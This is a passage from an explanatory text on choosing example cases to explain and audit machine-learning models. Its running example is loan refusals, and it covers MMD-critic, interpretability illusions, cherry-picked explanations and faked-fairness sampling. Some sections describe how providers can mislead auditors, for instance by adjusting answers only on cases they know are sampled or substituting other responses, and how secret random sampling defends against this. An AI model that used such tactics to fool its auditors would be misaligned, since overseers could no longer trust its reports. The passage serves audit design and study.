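| Postcode share | Number of refusals | Average similarity to all refusals | Similarity to the prototype | Witness function |
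|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.66 | 0.75 | −0.09 |
| 0.10 | 300 | 0.83 | 1.00 | −0.17 |
| 0.15 | 100 | 0.74 | 0.75 | −0.01 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The most ordinary refusals in the group score farthest from zero, at −0.17, because a single prototype in the middle makes the refusals look more alike than they are. The six postcode-driven refusals score only 0.01. The prototype is nothing like them, but there are too few of them to change the first term much. If MMD-critic used the witness function alone, its first 299 criticisms would all be refusals with a share of 0.10.

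MMD-critic prevents this by adding a term that rewards variety, log det K, where K is the table of similarities between the chosen criticisms. For two criticisms with similarity k, the term equals log(1 − k²), which is 0 if they have nothing in common and falls toward negative infinity as they become identical.

Suppose the first criticism is a refusal with a share of 0.10. A second refusal like it would score minus infinity. A refusal with a share of 0.20 would add 0.08 − 0.29 = −0.21, and a postcode-driven refusal would add 0.01 + 0 = 0.01. The postcode-driven refusal becomes the second criticism entirely because of the variety term. Jitkrittum's slides include the question of what would happen without this term. In this example, the reviewer would read hundreds of nearly identical files first.

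A reviewer who wants to know what the prototype missed could also ignore negative values, since they indicate cases like the prototype. The first criticism would then have a share of 0.20 and the second 0.90.

The witness function works with prototypes from any source, so a lender that already uses medoids can add criticisms without changing how it picks them. But which cases count as criticisms depends on the prototypes. The cats in cartons would have been good criticisms of the single prototype, but they became one of the prototypes when the researchers allowed eight.

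### The MMD-critic pilot

Kim and colleagues ran a pilot study to see whether criticisms help people. For each question, participants saw six groups of closely related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and chose which group a new image belonged to. Guessing would give the right answer about 17% of the time. Four men took part, each working under all four conditions in a balanced order. Each answered 21 questions, the first three for practice.

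| Images shown for each group | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 20% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 41% | 1.04 |
| All images | 56% | 33% | 1.86 |
| Random selection | 55% | 38% | 1.31 |

The "all images" condition had 100 images of each kind of animal. The other three conditions had equal numbers of images, so the advantage of adding criticisms didn't come from showing more pictures. However, participants took about a third longer with criticisms than with prototypes alone.

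A study of four people can establish very little. They gave 72 answers that counted, or about 18 per condition if the conditions were evenly divided. The gap between prototypes alone and prototypes with criticisms is then about two answers, or roughly one standard error, even if every answer were independent, and answers from the same person generally aren't. On the same assumptions, the gap between prototypes with criticisms and a random selection is more than two standard errors. This is some evidence that well-chosen images help, but not that adding criticisms does.

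One of the paper's peer reviewers pointed out that participants might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms. Another objected that choosing criticisms looked like choosing outliers, and that the researchers hadn't compared their method with any existing one for finding outliers. The participants also only sorted animals into groups, whereas a reviewer of loan refusals has to decide whether a model's reasons are acceptable.

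### Similar explanations, different correctness

Attributions don't reveal a wrongly recorded debt. If loan 3 has such an error, it still has the same shares as loans 2 and 4, so no number of groups will separate them, and the witness function gives all three the same value. The reviewer needs other information to find the error.

If someone knows the right answers, a program can look for groups in which the model makes unusually many mistakes. Medical researchers are particularly interested in this because of hidden stratification, in which a model performs well on average but fails on a clinically important subset of patients. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that these subsets often don't match the categories in the patients' records, so comparing error rates by age or sex may not reveal them.

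*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a search for such subsets among chest X-rays read by a model that detects enlarged hearts. The researchers wanted subgroups with large differences in performance whose members were similar to one another, so that a shared characteristic could explain the failures. They identified the subgroups on one set of X-rays, then sorted a separate test set into the same subgroups. The separate test set is important because a search through many possible subgroups will find some that look bad by chance. As a further check, they added artificial marks to some images to create subgroups for which they knew the model's true performance.

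The subgroups in that study weren't based on explanations, but a reviewer could combine the two approaches by calculating the error rate within each group of similar explanations. If the rate is high, or much higher in one part of the group than another, the reviewer shouldn't judge the rest of the group by one accurate file.

A lender has a harder time, because it never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It can still check the facts behind the decision. For example, a program could compare the debt recorded in every refusal with a credit agency's figure and list the mismatches. This would catch the error in loan 3 without anyone reading loans 2 and 4.

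### What to show beside the representative

Group size and spread take one line each to report. Dreyer and colleagues give two such figures for each prototype in their examples: the number of training images closest to it and its similarity to the class average. They also suggest attaching a warning to predictions that resemble a suspect prototype. Their example is a prototype for "buckeye", a kind of chestnut, that shows the whole tree instead of the nut. A lender could attach the same kind of warning to refusals that resemble loan 9, so that someone checks them again before upholding them.

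A boundary case is a member at the edge of a group, and it can be more useful than the medoid when a reviewer has to make one decision for the whole group. Among the debt-driven loans, loan 6 has the largest postcode share, at 0.20. If the reviewer can accept that share, the smaller ones in loans 1 to 5 should be acceptable too, at least on the balance of reasons. Accepting the medoid's share of 0.10 doesn't show that loan 6 is acceptable. So loan 6, which was a poor choice to represent all eleven loans, is probably the best second file for the debt group. With many features, a group has many edges, and one boundary case will not cover them all.

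A rule can describe the group directly. Menis-Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Prototypes*, argue that people often can't tell what makes an example typical. Their example is a picture of five objects that differ in size, colour, material and shape. The picture belongs to its class because it contains a small metal cube and a small sphere. Someone who sees only the picture might think the colours or positions matter, even if boxes mark the two relevant objects.

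They therefore pair each prototype with a rule that applies only to members of its class. The prototype is the case that fits the rule with the least additional detail, so nothing irrelevant distracts the reader. This seems a good way to illustrate a rule, but it is less suitable for checking a group of refusals, because the simplest file is also the least likely to contain a complication.

Most rule-based clustering methods use rules to form the groups in the first place, and *Interpretable Clustering* (2024), a survey, found little research on describing groups that already exist. One tool that does this is Cluster-Explorer, which Ofek and Somech (2024), in *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer*, built to search for short rules. They judge a rule by three measures:

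- Coverage is the percentage of the group that fits the rule.
- Separation error is the percentage of the cases fitting the rule that belong to other groups.
- Conciseness is one divided by the number of conditions in the rule.

In one example from census data, the rule requires an age between 16 and 35 and an education level within a certain range. It covers 92% of the group, and 4% of the people who fit it are outside the group.

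Rules like this would expose the problem with loan 6. The rule "debt has at least 80% of the attribution" describes loan 6 but covers only six of the eleven loans, or 55%. A rule on postcode share could cover all eleven, but it would have to allow anything from 0.05 to 0.95. From either rule, the reviewer could see that the group contains refusals quite unlike the file they have read. The accurate description is "mostly debt or mostly postcode", but Cluster-Explorer joins conditions only with "and". Ofek and Somech leave "or" to future work.

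They also asked 12 people with a background in computer science to rate explanations of groups from three datasets on a scale from 1 to 7. The participants didn't know which method had produced each explanation.

| Explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Rules from Cluster-Explorer | 5.92 |
| Rules from SkopeRules, an existing tool | 3.71 |
| Rules from a decision tree | 3.42 |
| Centroid | 1.70 |

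Ofek and Somech use "centroid" here to mean the real case closest to the mean, so a lender might actually use this selection rule. Participants generally found these cases too complex and hard to use. That is easy to believe, since a full record lists every feature without indicating which ones matter.

Participants saw each rule's coverage and separation error but no such figures for the centroids, so some of their preference for the rules may reflect the extra information and not the rules themselves. The ratings also measure what participants liked, and nobody tested whether seeing a rule led to better judgements about the group's members than seeing a case.

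A rule can't replace an applicant's file. A reviewer who reads only "debt has at least 80% of the attribution" can't notice that the applicant's debt figure looks wrong, or that the lender ignored a letter explaining the debt.

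## When the way of choosing cases distorts the picture

An accurate explanation of a real decision can still mislead a reviewer if the method of choosing decisions favours unusual cases. Suppose a reviewer has time for three of the eleven refusals. If the lender shows the three with the highest postcode shares, loans 9, 10 and 11, the model appears to refuse people because of where they live. If the lender shows three with the highest debt shares, such as loans 1, 2 and 3, postcode appears almost irrelevant.

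### Extreme cases

Researchers often try to work out what a neuron in a language model responds to by reading the texts that produce its highest activations. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested this method on BERT, a language model from Google, using 624,712 sentences from four collections: one of Quora questions, two from Wikipedia and one from online novels.

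For one neuron, the top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Anyone using only one collection would have formed a clear account of the neuron that the others contradicted.

The researchers also asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets chosen for high activation on a neuron, but in only 14% of the random sets. So most of the patterns were real, but they changed with the collection of text the sentences came from, and each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Patterns were just as common when the researchers replaced the neuron with a random combination of neurons, so finding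 a pattern is weak evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how the model arranges sentences internally. Similar sentences lie close together, so those at the far end of any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection occupies a different region, so it has different sentences at that end. Outliers also contributed, with the 1% of Quora sentences farthest from the rest accounting for 48% of all the top-ten places. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed them.

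Showing only a model's most confident decisions can also hide factors that decide close cases. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a risk score above 0.50, and living in certain postcodes adds 0.10 to the score. Postcode changes the outcome only for applicants from those postcodes who score between 0.50 and 0.60. A reviewer shown the ten highest scores, all above 0.80, sees only applicants the lender would have refused wherever they lived, and none of the narrow refusals in which postcode made the difference.

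### Sampling across the range

Later work on language models often looks at features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied one to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all the texts that activated it most strongly mentioned the bridge, but similar bridges and other tourist attractions also activated it less strongly.

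A description of a feature based only on the texts that activate it most strongly may not fit most of the texts that activate it. Those texts are still worth looking at, because the strongest activations arguably affect the model's behaviour most.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared three ways of choosing the texts from which a language model writes a feature's description: the texts with the highest activations, a random selection of activating texts, and a selection from every tenth of the activation range. They then tested whether a model given only the description could tell texts that activated the feature from texts that didn't. The test included ten texts from each tenth of the range.

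Descriptions based on the top texts were concise and good at ruling out texts that didn't activate the feature, but they missed many of the weaker activations. Descriptions based on the whole range covered more of these activations, but were sometimes too broad to mean much. The researchers point out that a test using only the top texts would not have revealed what the first kind of description missed. Whoever checks a description therefore needs cases from a wider range than those used to write it.

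Some recent studies combine top texts with others. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top texts and five from each quarter of the activation range. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) samples across the range and adds documents in which the feature is inactive. It then tests each description by asking a model which part of the range each of 50 documents came from.

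Other studies choose examples from closer to the top of the activation range. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes one method that draws 15 texts at random from the 1,000 with the highest activations. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) warns that extreme examples may not be typical, but still labels each feature from its ten highest-activating examples.

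The result from a small random sample can depend on which examples are drawn. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features several times with different random examples. For one scoring method on a small model, the draw accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, while the design of the autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. With three of the four scoring methods, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Average scores stayed fairly steady, so they did not reveal the problem. A reviewer can check for it by repeating the draw.

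Sampling across the range works well for the eleven loans. If a program sorts them by postcode share, splits them into loans 1 to 4, 5 to 8 and 9 to 11, and draws one from each part, the reviewer always sees at least one refusal of each kind. But this works because the program sorted by the factor that mattered, and sorting by income would not guarantee this result.

### Cases with clear explanations

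People presenting a model to others prefer examples that are easy to follow. Templeton and colleagues say that their first four features were "selected to have straightforward interpretations" and do not represent the rest. They then compare 100 random features with 100 random neurons, and find the features easier to interpret on average. Without the random sample, a reader could easily have assumed that most features were as clear as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

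The clearest explanations of loan refusals are usually those in which a single factor dominates. In the eleven refusals from the discussion of wide groups, the postcode share runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.10, so the two clearest cases are those at 0 and 1. A reviewer who saw only those two would conclude that the model refuses people either for debt or for postcode, but it combined both factors in the other nine.

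An explanation can also look clear because people are good at finding patterns. In the BERT study, at least one of the two annotators found a pattern in 52% of the random sets. Annotators' rates ranged from about 0.5 patterns per set to more than 1.5. A lender could measure how readily its own reviewers find patterns by mixing unlabelled random sets of refusals with the chosen ones. If reviewers find a convincing common reason in half of the random sets, finding one in a chosen set is weak evidence of how the model decides.

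### Cases chosen to flatter the model

A lender may also choose cases deliberately to hide a fault. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies this for explanations that describe a change that would have reversed a decision. In the paper's example, a lender tells a refused woman that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but the lender leaves out that the model would also have approved her if she had been a man.

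They call an explanation cherry-picked if it doesn't rank first under the lender's real selection rule. This lender says it prefers explanations with the fewest changes. The explanation about gender needs one change and the one about income and work needs two, so the lender broke its own rule by giving the one about income and work.

The lender could choose the rule afterwards to avoid being caught. In another example with five possible explanations, the one with the fewest changes involves gender, but the one with the smallest overall distance does not. Both rules are standard, and an auditor told only about the distance rule would find that the lender had followed it.

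The same trick works with representatives. A lender that wants to hide the role of postcode can treat the eleven refusals as one group, show only loan 6 and truthfully say that it used the medoid. Loans 2 and 3 tie for medoid of the debt group, so if loan 3 contains a wrongly recorded debt, the lender can show loan 2 instead.

Such choices are hard to detect afterwards. Hinns and colleagues compared ordinary explanations with ones from a program that never altered sensitive features such as sex. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the restricted program's explanations needed fewer changes on average and so looked better by that measure. An auditor with the lender's code who can reproduce every reported explanation still can't tell whether the lender tried other settings and discarded the results.

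### Subsets that look representative

Publishing more cases doesn't solve the problem if the lender still chooses them. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) examines a decision-maker who publishes part of its records as evidence of fairness. An invented example shows why such a subset can match the full records and still mislead.

| Records | Area | Approved | Refused | Approval rate |
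|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | North | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| All 200 | South | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Published 80 | North | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Published 80 | South | 20 | 20 | 50% |

Half of the published applicants come from each area, and half of all published applicants got a loan, as in the full records. An auditor who checks those two figures will find nothing wrong, but the gap of 20 percentage points between the areas' approval rates has disappeared. Neither figure measures how decisions relate to area, which is where the unfairness lies.

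A crude selection like this one might leave other traces. Approved applicants tend to have higher incomes, so publishing too few approvals from the north would make northern applicants look slightly poorer than they are. Fukuchi and colleagues show that a dishonest decision-maker can keep these traces small as well. In a simulated loan example, the true gap was 20 points, but the gap in the published subset was less than 10. At the most favourable setting, a standard statistical test flagged the subset about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it flags honest samples.

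The auditor in these experiments had an independent sample of applicants but did not know what the model had decided about them. The auditor could therefore check whether the published applicants looked typical, but not whether the published decisions were typical for such applicants.

An auditor with every applicant and every decision can calculate the true gap. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) ask whether a supervisory authority with this access could also recognise a misleading subset by comparing it with the full data. They measure fairness by dividing the lower group's rate of favourable outcomes by the higher group's, so 1 means equal rates. On one set of census records the true ratio was 0.30. The highest ratio in a subset that passed all seven of their statistical tests was 0.54 when the subset contained 10% of the data, and 0.42 when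 it contained 20%.

Larger samples therefore make it harder to mislead, but not impossible. On a bank fraud dataset with a true ratio of 0.35, a 20% subset could still reach 0.80 without being detected. Lafargue and colleagues recommend combining several tests, requiring large samples, and not letting the audited company choose the subset freely. They also want auditors to have access to the full data or the right to request more of it. In a review of refusals, the equivalent is having the attributions for every decision. An auditor who had them could count five postcode-driven loans out of eleven, whichever files the lender chose to show.

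Full records are less useful if the company might falsify the answers in them. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Networks given only the final predictions did no better than chance, regardless of the number of queries. Adding the model's raw scores and internal layers improved detection. When the task was estimating a fairness gap, however, extra queries reduced the error more than access to the model's internals did.

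An auditor worried about selective disclosure mainly needs the complete set of decisions and the right to choose among them. An auditor who suspects false answers also needs to see inside the model or have outside evidence to compare the answers with. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes that auditors collect their own labelled cases and keep them private. If the company's answers fit those labels much worse than a reasonable model's would, the auditor has grounds for suspicion.

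### Fixing the rule and moving the draw

A lender has much less freedom if it commits to a selection rule before anyone knows which cases the rule will pick. For medoids, the rule should specify the explanation method, the distance, the number of groups, any random seeds and how to break ties. Hinns and colleagues also recommend shared standards for each sector, such as banking, so that companies don't write their own rules.

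Someone other than the lender or the model's developer should then make the selection. *Don't look now* describes a way to do this for US water utilities, which must check a random sample of the pipes they have listed as free of lead. At present each utility draws its own sample. *Don't look now* (2026) proposes a different procedure:

1. Each utility files a checksum of its list of pipes, a short code that would reveal any later change to the list.
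2. Once every utility has filed, the agency publishes a random number that neither side chose.
3. The list and the number together determine the sample by a fixed calculation, which anyone can repeat.

A lender could do the same with its list of refusals. This would protect an honest lender too, since it could prove it hadn't picked the files itself. But the list has to be complete. The rule for pipes excludes any that a utility has already confirmed as lead-free by visual inspection, so utilities can influence what gets tested by choosing which pipes to inspect first. Similarly, a lender might keep some awkward refusals off the list by recording them as withdrawn applications.

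When the auditor is querying a live model, it can also help to hide the sample from the model's provider. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that a provider who knows the sample can adjust its answers on those cases alone. If the sample is random and secret, the provider has to make its answers fairer across the whole set of candidate cases to be confident of passing.

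### Random cases beside the chosen ones

Random cases make it possible to calculate how likely a reviewer is to miss something. Suppose a fraction q of a large group has some pattern. One random case lacks the pattern with probability 1 − q. If the reviewer reads m independent random cases, the chance that all of them lack it is

(1 − q)ᵐ.

To have a 95% chance of seeing the pattern at least once, the reviewer needs this to be at most 0.05, which means that

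m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q).

For a pattern in 5% of cases, this gives 58.4, so the reviewer needs 59 cases. When q is small, 3/q is a good approximation.

| Frequency of the pattern | Chance that ten random cases all miss it | Cases for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cases for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 | 459 |
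| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Hinns and colleagues give an example of a sample that was too small. Their fictional lender secretly avoided explanations involving sensitive features, but the first ten cases all fitted its stated rule. Eight of the first 100 did not. At that rate, ten random cases would all fit the rule about 43% of the time.

The formula needs a small correction for short lists, because a reviewer wouldn't read the same file twice. If the reviewer reads three random loans from the eleven, the chance of missing all five postcode-driven refusals is 6/11 × 5/10 × 4/9, or 12%. A reviewer who reads only the medoid, loan 6, will always miss them, compared with 55% of the time for a single random loan. If the reviewer reads loan 6 and then three random loans from the other ten, the chance of missing the postcode pattern is 8%.

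By the same calculation, if 59 randomly chosen refusals all have acceptable reasons, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the group have unacceptable ones. With ten randomly chosen refusals, all acceptable, the reviewer can say with the same confidence only that the figure is below about 26%. If the lender chose the ten, the reviewer can't set any such limit, because the calculation depends on every refusal having an equal chance of selection.

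It also assumes that reviewers recognise a problem when they see it. If they notice it only half the time, a pattern that appears in 5% of cases is as hard to find as one that appears in 2.5% of cases and is always noticed, so they need to review 119 cases instead of 59.

Reading random cases is an inefficient way to learn how the cases in a group vary. In the group of 606 refusals with six postcode-driven ones, about half of a random sample would have a postcode share of exactly 0.10, so the reviewer would keep reading similar reasons. Ten random files would miss all six postcode-driven refusals about 90% of the time, whereas MMD-critic chose one of the six as its second criticism. Most reviewers don't have the budget to find a fault that affects one decision in a thousand by reading random cases.

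A reviewer with time for ten files might read five chosen for variety and five drawn at random. The random five have a 97% chance of including at least one example of a pattern that affects half the group, so they are a good check on whether the chosen files have badly misrepresented the group. They have only a 23% chance of including an example of a pattern that affects 5% of it, so the reviewer would depend mostly on the other five to find the rarer problems.

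## What experiments show about people judging models from chosen examples

An experiment can test whether examples help people judge a model, or whether some ways of choosing examples help more than others. To compare ways of choosing, researchers have to give every participant the same kind of material and vary only the cases it comes from. Many studies instead compare people who see examples with people who see none. If the first group does better, that supports showing examples, but randomly chosen ones might have worked just as well.

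The participants' task also matters. Researchers can test understanding by having participants predict a model's output or spot its mistakes, but not by asking how much they trust the model, because a reviewer who trusts a faulty model more after seeing examples has become worse at the job.

### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

SP-LIME picks cases that together cover a model's important features. It beat random choice in tests with simulated users who recognised every misleading feature they were shown. Ribeiro and colleagues then tested it with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The workers had a basic knowledge of religion but were not experts in machine learning.

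Participants had to choose between two classifiers that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One relied on words such as "Posting". The researchers had trained the other after removing many such words by hand. They ran both on 819 web pages about each subject to find out which worked better outside the newsgroups.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on web pages |
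|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by test accuracy would have picked the original, which was the worse one.

Each worker saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for at most six posts, with at most six words per explanation. Four settings, with 100 workers each, combined two explanation methods (LIME and a simpler one) with two ways of choosing posts (SP-LIME's rule and random choice). Workers were good at finding the better classifier in every setting, but they did much better with SP-LIME's posts than with random ones. Both groups saw the same kind of explanation, so the comparison tested how the posts were chosen.

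Random choice probably did fairly well because the fault was so common. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, so six random posts would include it at least once about 77% of the time. The result is a poor guide to faults that affect one case in a hundred. SP-LIME might have a bigger advantage with such rare faults, or it might miss them, since its importance scores are higher for features that appear often.

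In a second experiment, workers tried to repair the original classifier. Ten workers each looked at ten posts, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words they thought the classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained the classifier separately for each worker without those words. Five new workers then reviewed each of the ten new classifiers, which led to 50 more. Another five reviewed each of those 50, which led to 250 classifiers by the end of the third round.

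Accuracy on the web pages, which the workers never saw, improved under both selection rules, but more under SP-LIME's. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work. Workers removed an average of 200 words with SP-LIME's posts and 157 with random ones. Since workers see at most 300 words in three rounds, part of SP-LIME's advantage may be that its posts repeated fewer words, which gave workers more distinct words to remove.

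In both experiments, ordinary people could easily tell that a word had nothing to do with religion. A reviewer of refused loans has a harder task, because a postcode might reflect a real difference in risk or stand in for something the lender shouldn't use. Better coverage would bring postcode to the reviewer's attention but wouldn't show which of these is true.

### Explanations for the same cases

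Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with huskies and wolves can show what explanations add, but it did not test the choice of cases. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" for any image with snow or a light background at the bottom.

They then showed ten of its predictions, also picked by hand, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier was correct on eight images and misclassified the other two, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw the same ten images with explanations, and answered the questions again.

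| Students who | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible reason | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students were right to trust this classifier less. But the study didn't include a good classifier for comparison, so we can't tell from the trust figures whether the explanations made students more discerning or only more suspicious. The increase in students who mentioned snow is better evidence of understanding, because students who were only more suspicious wouldn't have known where the problem was. Still, some of them might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway, and the study had no group that looked twice without explanations.

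The two mistakes in the set were still useful to the students, because a classifier that recognised snow and one that recognised wolves would have given the same answers on the other eight images. But mistakes without explanations may not be enough. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people looked at many of a newsgroup classifier's errors and still didn't notice the serious problems in the data.

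Ibrahim and colleagues ran two small studies of Global Attribution Mapping, their method for grouping attributions and summarising each group by its medoid. Both used applications for home equity credit. In the first, they trained a network on seven useful features and three columns of random noise, and removed the feature names. They gave 55 Mechanical Turk workers a bar chart of the method's explanation and asked them to remove the three least important features. Workers chose the noise features in 94% of responses.

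Someone guessing three of the ten features would find all three noise features only once in 120 tries, so the workers clearly understood the chart. But they only had to pick the three features with the lowest importance. Without feature names, they could not judge whether the model's reasons were sound. The study also had no group that used a different method.

In the second study, 55 credit-modelling practitioners saw explanations from both Global Attribution Mapping and SP-LIME, and said which made it more intuitive to improve the model. They split almost evenly between Global Attribution Mapping, SP-LIME and no preference. The study compared two ways of summarising a model, but only by asking for opinions. None of the practitioners used either one to improve a model.

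### Predicting when a driving agent will fail

In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) studied an agent (a program that chooses one action after another) that had learned to drive a car around a simulated track. Their method picks one real situation as the prototype for each type of action, such as braking or turning left. The agent then chooses its action by comparing the current situation with the prototypes.

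Twenty-five people saw the prototypes. Another 25 were told only that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Both groups looked at 20 situations and rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely. In ten of these, the car was on its usual kind of track and drove safely, and the two groups gave similar ratings. In the other ten, the car met new types of road and red obstacles and failed, and the group that had seen the prototypes gave lower, more accurate ratings than the other group.

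Vamshi and Yang plot their results but report no test statistics, so it is hard to tell how large the difference was or whether it could be due to chance. A more basic problem is that every unfamiliar situation ended in failure, so people who rated a scene as unsafe just because it looked nothing like the prototypes would have been right every time. Testing whether people understood the agent would have required some unfamiliar situations that the car handled well.

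The main comparison was between prototypes and no explanation, so it doesn't show that the researchers' way of choosing prototypes matters. The researchers also asked participants how well each prototype represented its action. Prototypes picked by people got slightly higher ratings than those picked automatically for every action except accelerating, where the ratings were about equal. Nobody tested whether the prototypes picked by people led to better predictions.

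### Typical examples and close ones

The training cases nearest to an odd input are often odd themselves, so they can make a model's mistake look reasonable. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested whether typical examples make mistakes easier to spot. They used handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script, because they wanted participants who did not know the script.

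Each of 98 participants judged 36 predictions by a neural network, half of them wrong. Beside each image were three training images of the digit that the network had predicted. One group saw the image's nearest neighbours among them. The other saw images chosen by a new method:

1. The program uses LIME to find the parts of the image that matter most for each digit, and a second method to check that those parts matter across many images.
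2. It takes the median value of each pixel over all the training images of a digit, which gives a typical image, or prototype.
3. It picks the three training images of the predicted digit that differ least from the prototype in the parts that matter.

The distance in the third step does not depend on the image the participant is judging, so the examples work more like representatives of the digit than like ordinary neighbours.

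| Measure | Typical examples | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of wrong predictions, where 5 means correct | 2.49 | 2.83 |
| Average rating of correct predictions | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Judgements that were right | 70% | 65% |
| Judgements that were wrong | 17% | 21% |
| Seconds per prediction | 12.9 | 15.7 |

Every participant saw three examples, so this study did test the choice of cases. Ratings of wrong predictions differed between the groups by about 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Ratings of correct predictions hardly differed, so the gap did not come from a general suspicion of the network. The group with typical examples made about two more correct judgements out of 36.

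Better examples improved people's judgement when the network was wrong, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the system, their satisfaction with it, or how helpful they found the examples. Both groups found the examples less helpful when the network was wrong.

The study had no group without examples, so it can't show how much either kind helped overall. The digits were also clean and centred, and half of the predictions were wrong, a far higher share than a reviewer would usually face. Still, the result suggests a use for medoids other than extending a verdict. A lender could put the medoid of the debt group beside an unusual refusal from that group to show the reviewer how the two differ.

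### Choosing examples by modelling the viewer

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) chose examples according to what a viewer would probably conclude from them. Participants saw a photograph and two categories, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and guessed which one a neural network had chosen, whether or not that choice was correct.

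Bayesian teaching needs a simulated viewer. The researchers used a copy of the network with a different final layer, which could learn from a few examples. For a photograph x that the network had labelled y, the probability of choosing a set of examples E was

P(E) ∝ f(y | x, E),

where f is the probability that the simulated viewer labels x as y after learning from E. A helpful set contained two images from each category that made the simulated viewer likely to agree with the network. The researchers applied the same idea to individual pixels to produce heatmaps of the parts of each image that mattered.

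They compared 76 people who saw no explanations with 66 who saw helpful examples and heatmaps. Each person made about 150 predictions.

| Predictions that matched the network's answer | No explanations | Helpful examples and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Photographs the network got right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Photographs the network got wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

Without explanations, people predicted the network's classifications no better than chance. They mostly assumed that the network would classify the photographs as they did, which the researchers call belief projection. This led to wrong predictions because the network misclassified two thirds of the photographs. Projection was strongest for familiar categories. The explanations weakened it, so people expected more mistakes, including some that the network hadn't made.

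Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the network is wrong. If people's success rates on right and wrong answers stayed the same, the explanations would improve their predictions only for a network that was right less than about 64% of the time. For a network that was right 90% of the time, the explanations would lower the share of predictions that matched its answers from 80% to 75%. A reviewer looking for faults might accept that drop, because a missed fault usually does more harm than a false alarm.

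The full experiment had 631 participants in 15 conditions, which let the researchers separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the examples. The heatmaps improved participants' predictions when the network was wrong and worsened them when it was right. Seeing examples, compared with seeing none, made no significant difference in either case.

When the network was right, helpful sets of examples roughly doubled the odds of a correct prediction compared with random sets, but they had no significant effect when the network was wrong. The researchers spread the "random" sets evenly from the most misleading to the most helpful, so these sets may have been more misleading than an ordinary random sample. The advantage over an ordinary sample could be smaller.

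This seems to conflict with Ford and Keane's finding that better examples help people notice errors, but the tasks were different. Ford and Keane's participants couldn't read the script, so they had few ideas of their own to project onto the network and had to rely on the examples. They also had to say whether the network was right, whereas Yang and colleagues' participants had to predict which of two categories it had chosen, often for objects they knew well. Loan reviewers are probably more like Yang and colleagues' participants, since they have their own ideas of why a lender should refuse someone.

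Yang and colleagues found that, for photographs the network got right, a simulated viewer's answers predicted which examples would help people and which would mislead them. A dishonest lender could also use this calculation to find accurate cases that leave a false impression.

In *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies*, Yeung, Joshi and colleagues (2020) chose explanations using each viewer's actual mistakes instead of a simulated viewer. Participants tried to predict how a network would classify two similar Japanese characters. After each attempt, a program identified the kind of prediction the person had misjudged most, such as false positives, and explained cases of that kind next. The comparison group got explanations for a randomly chosen kind of prediction.

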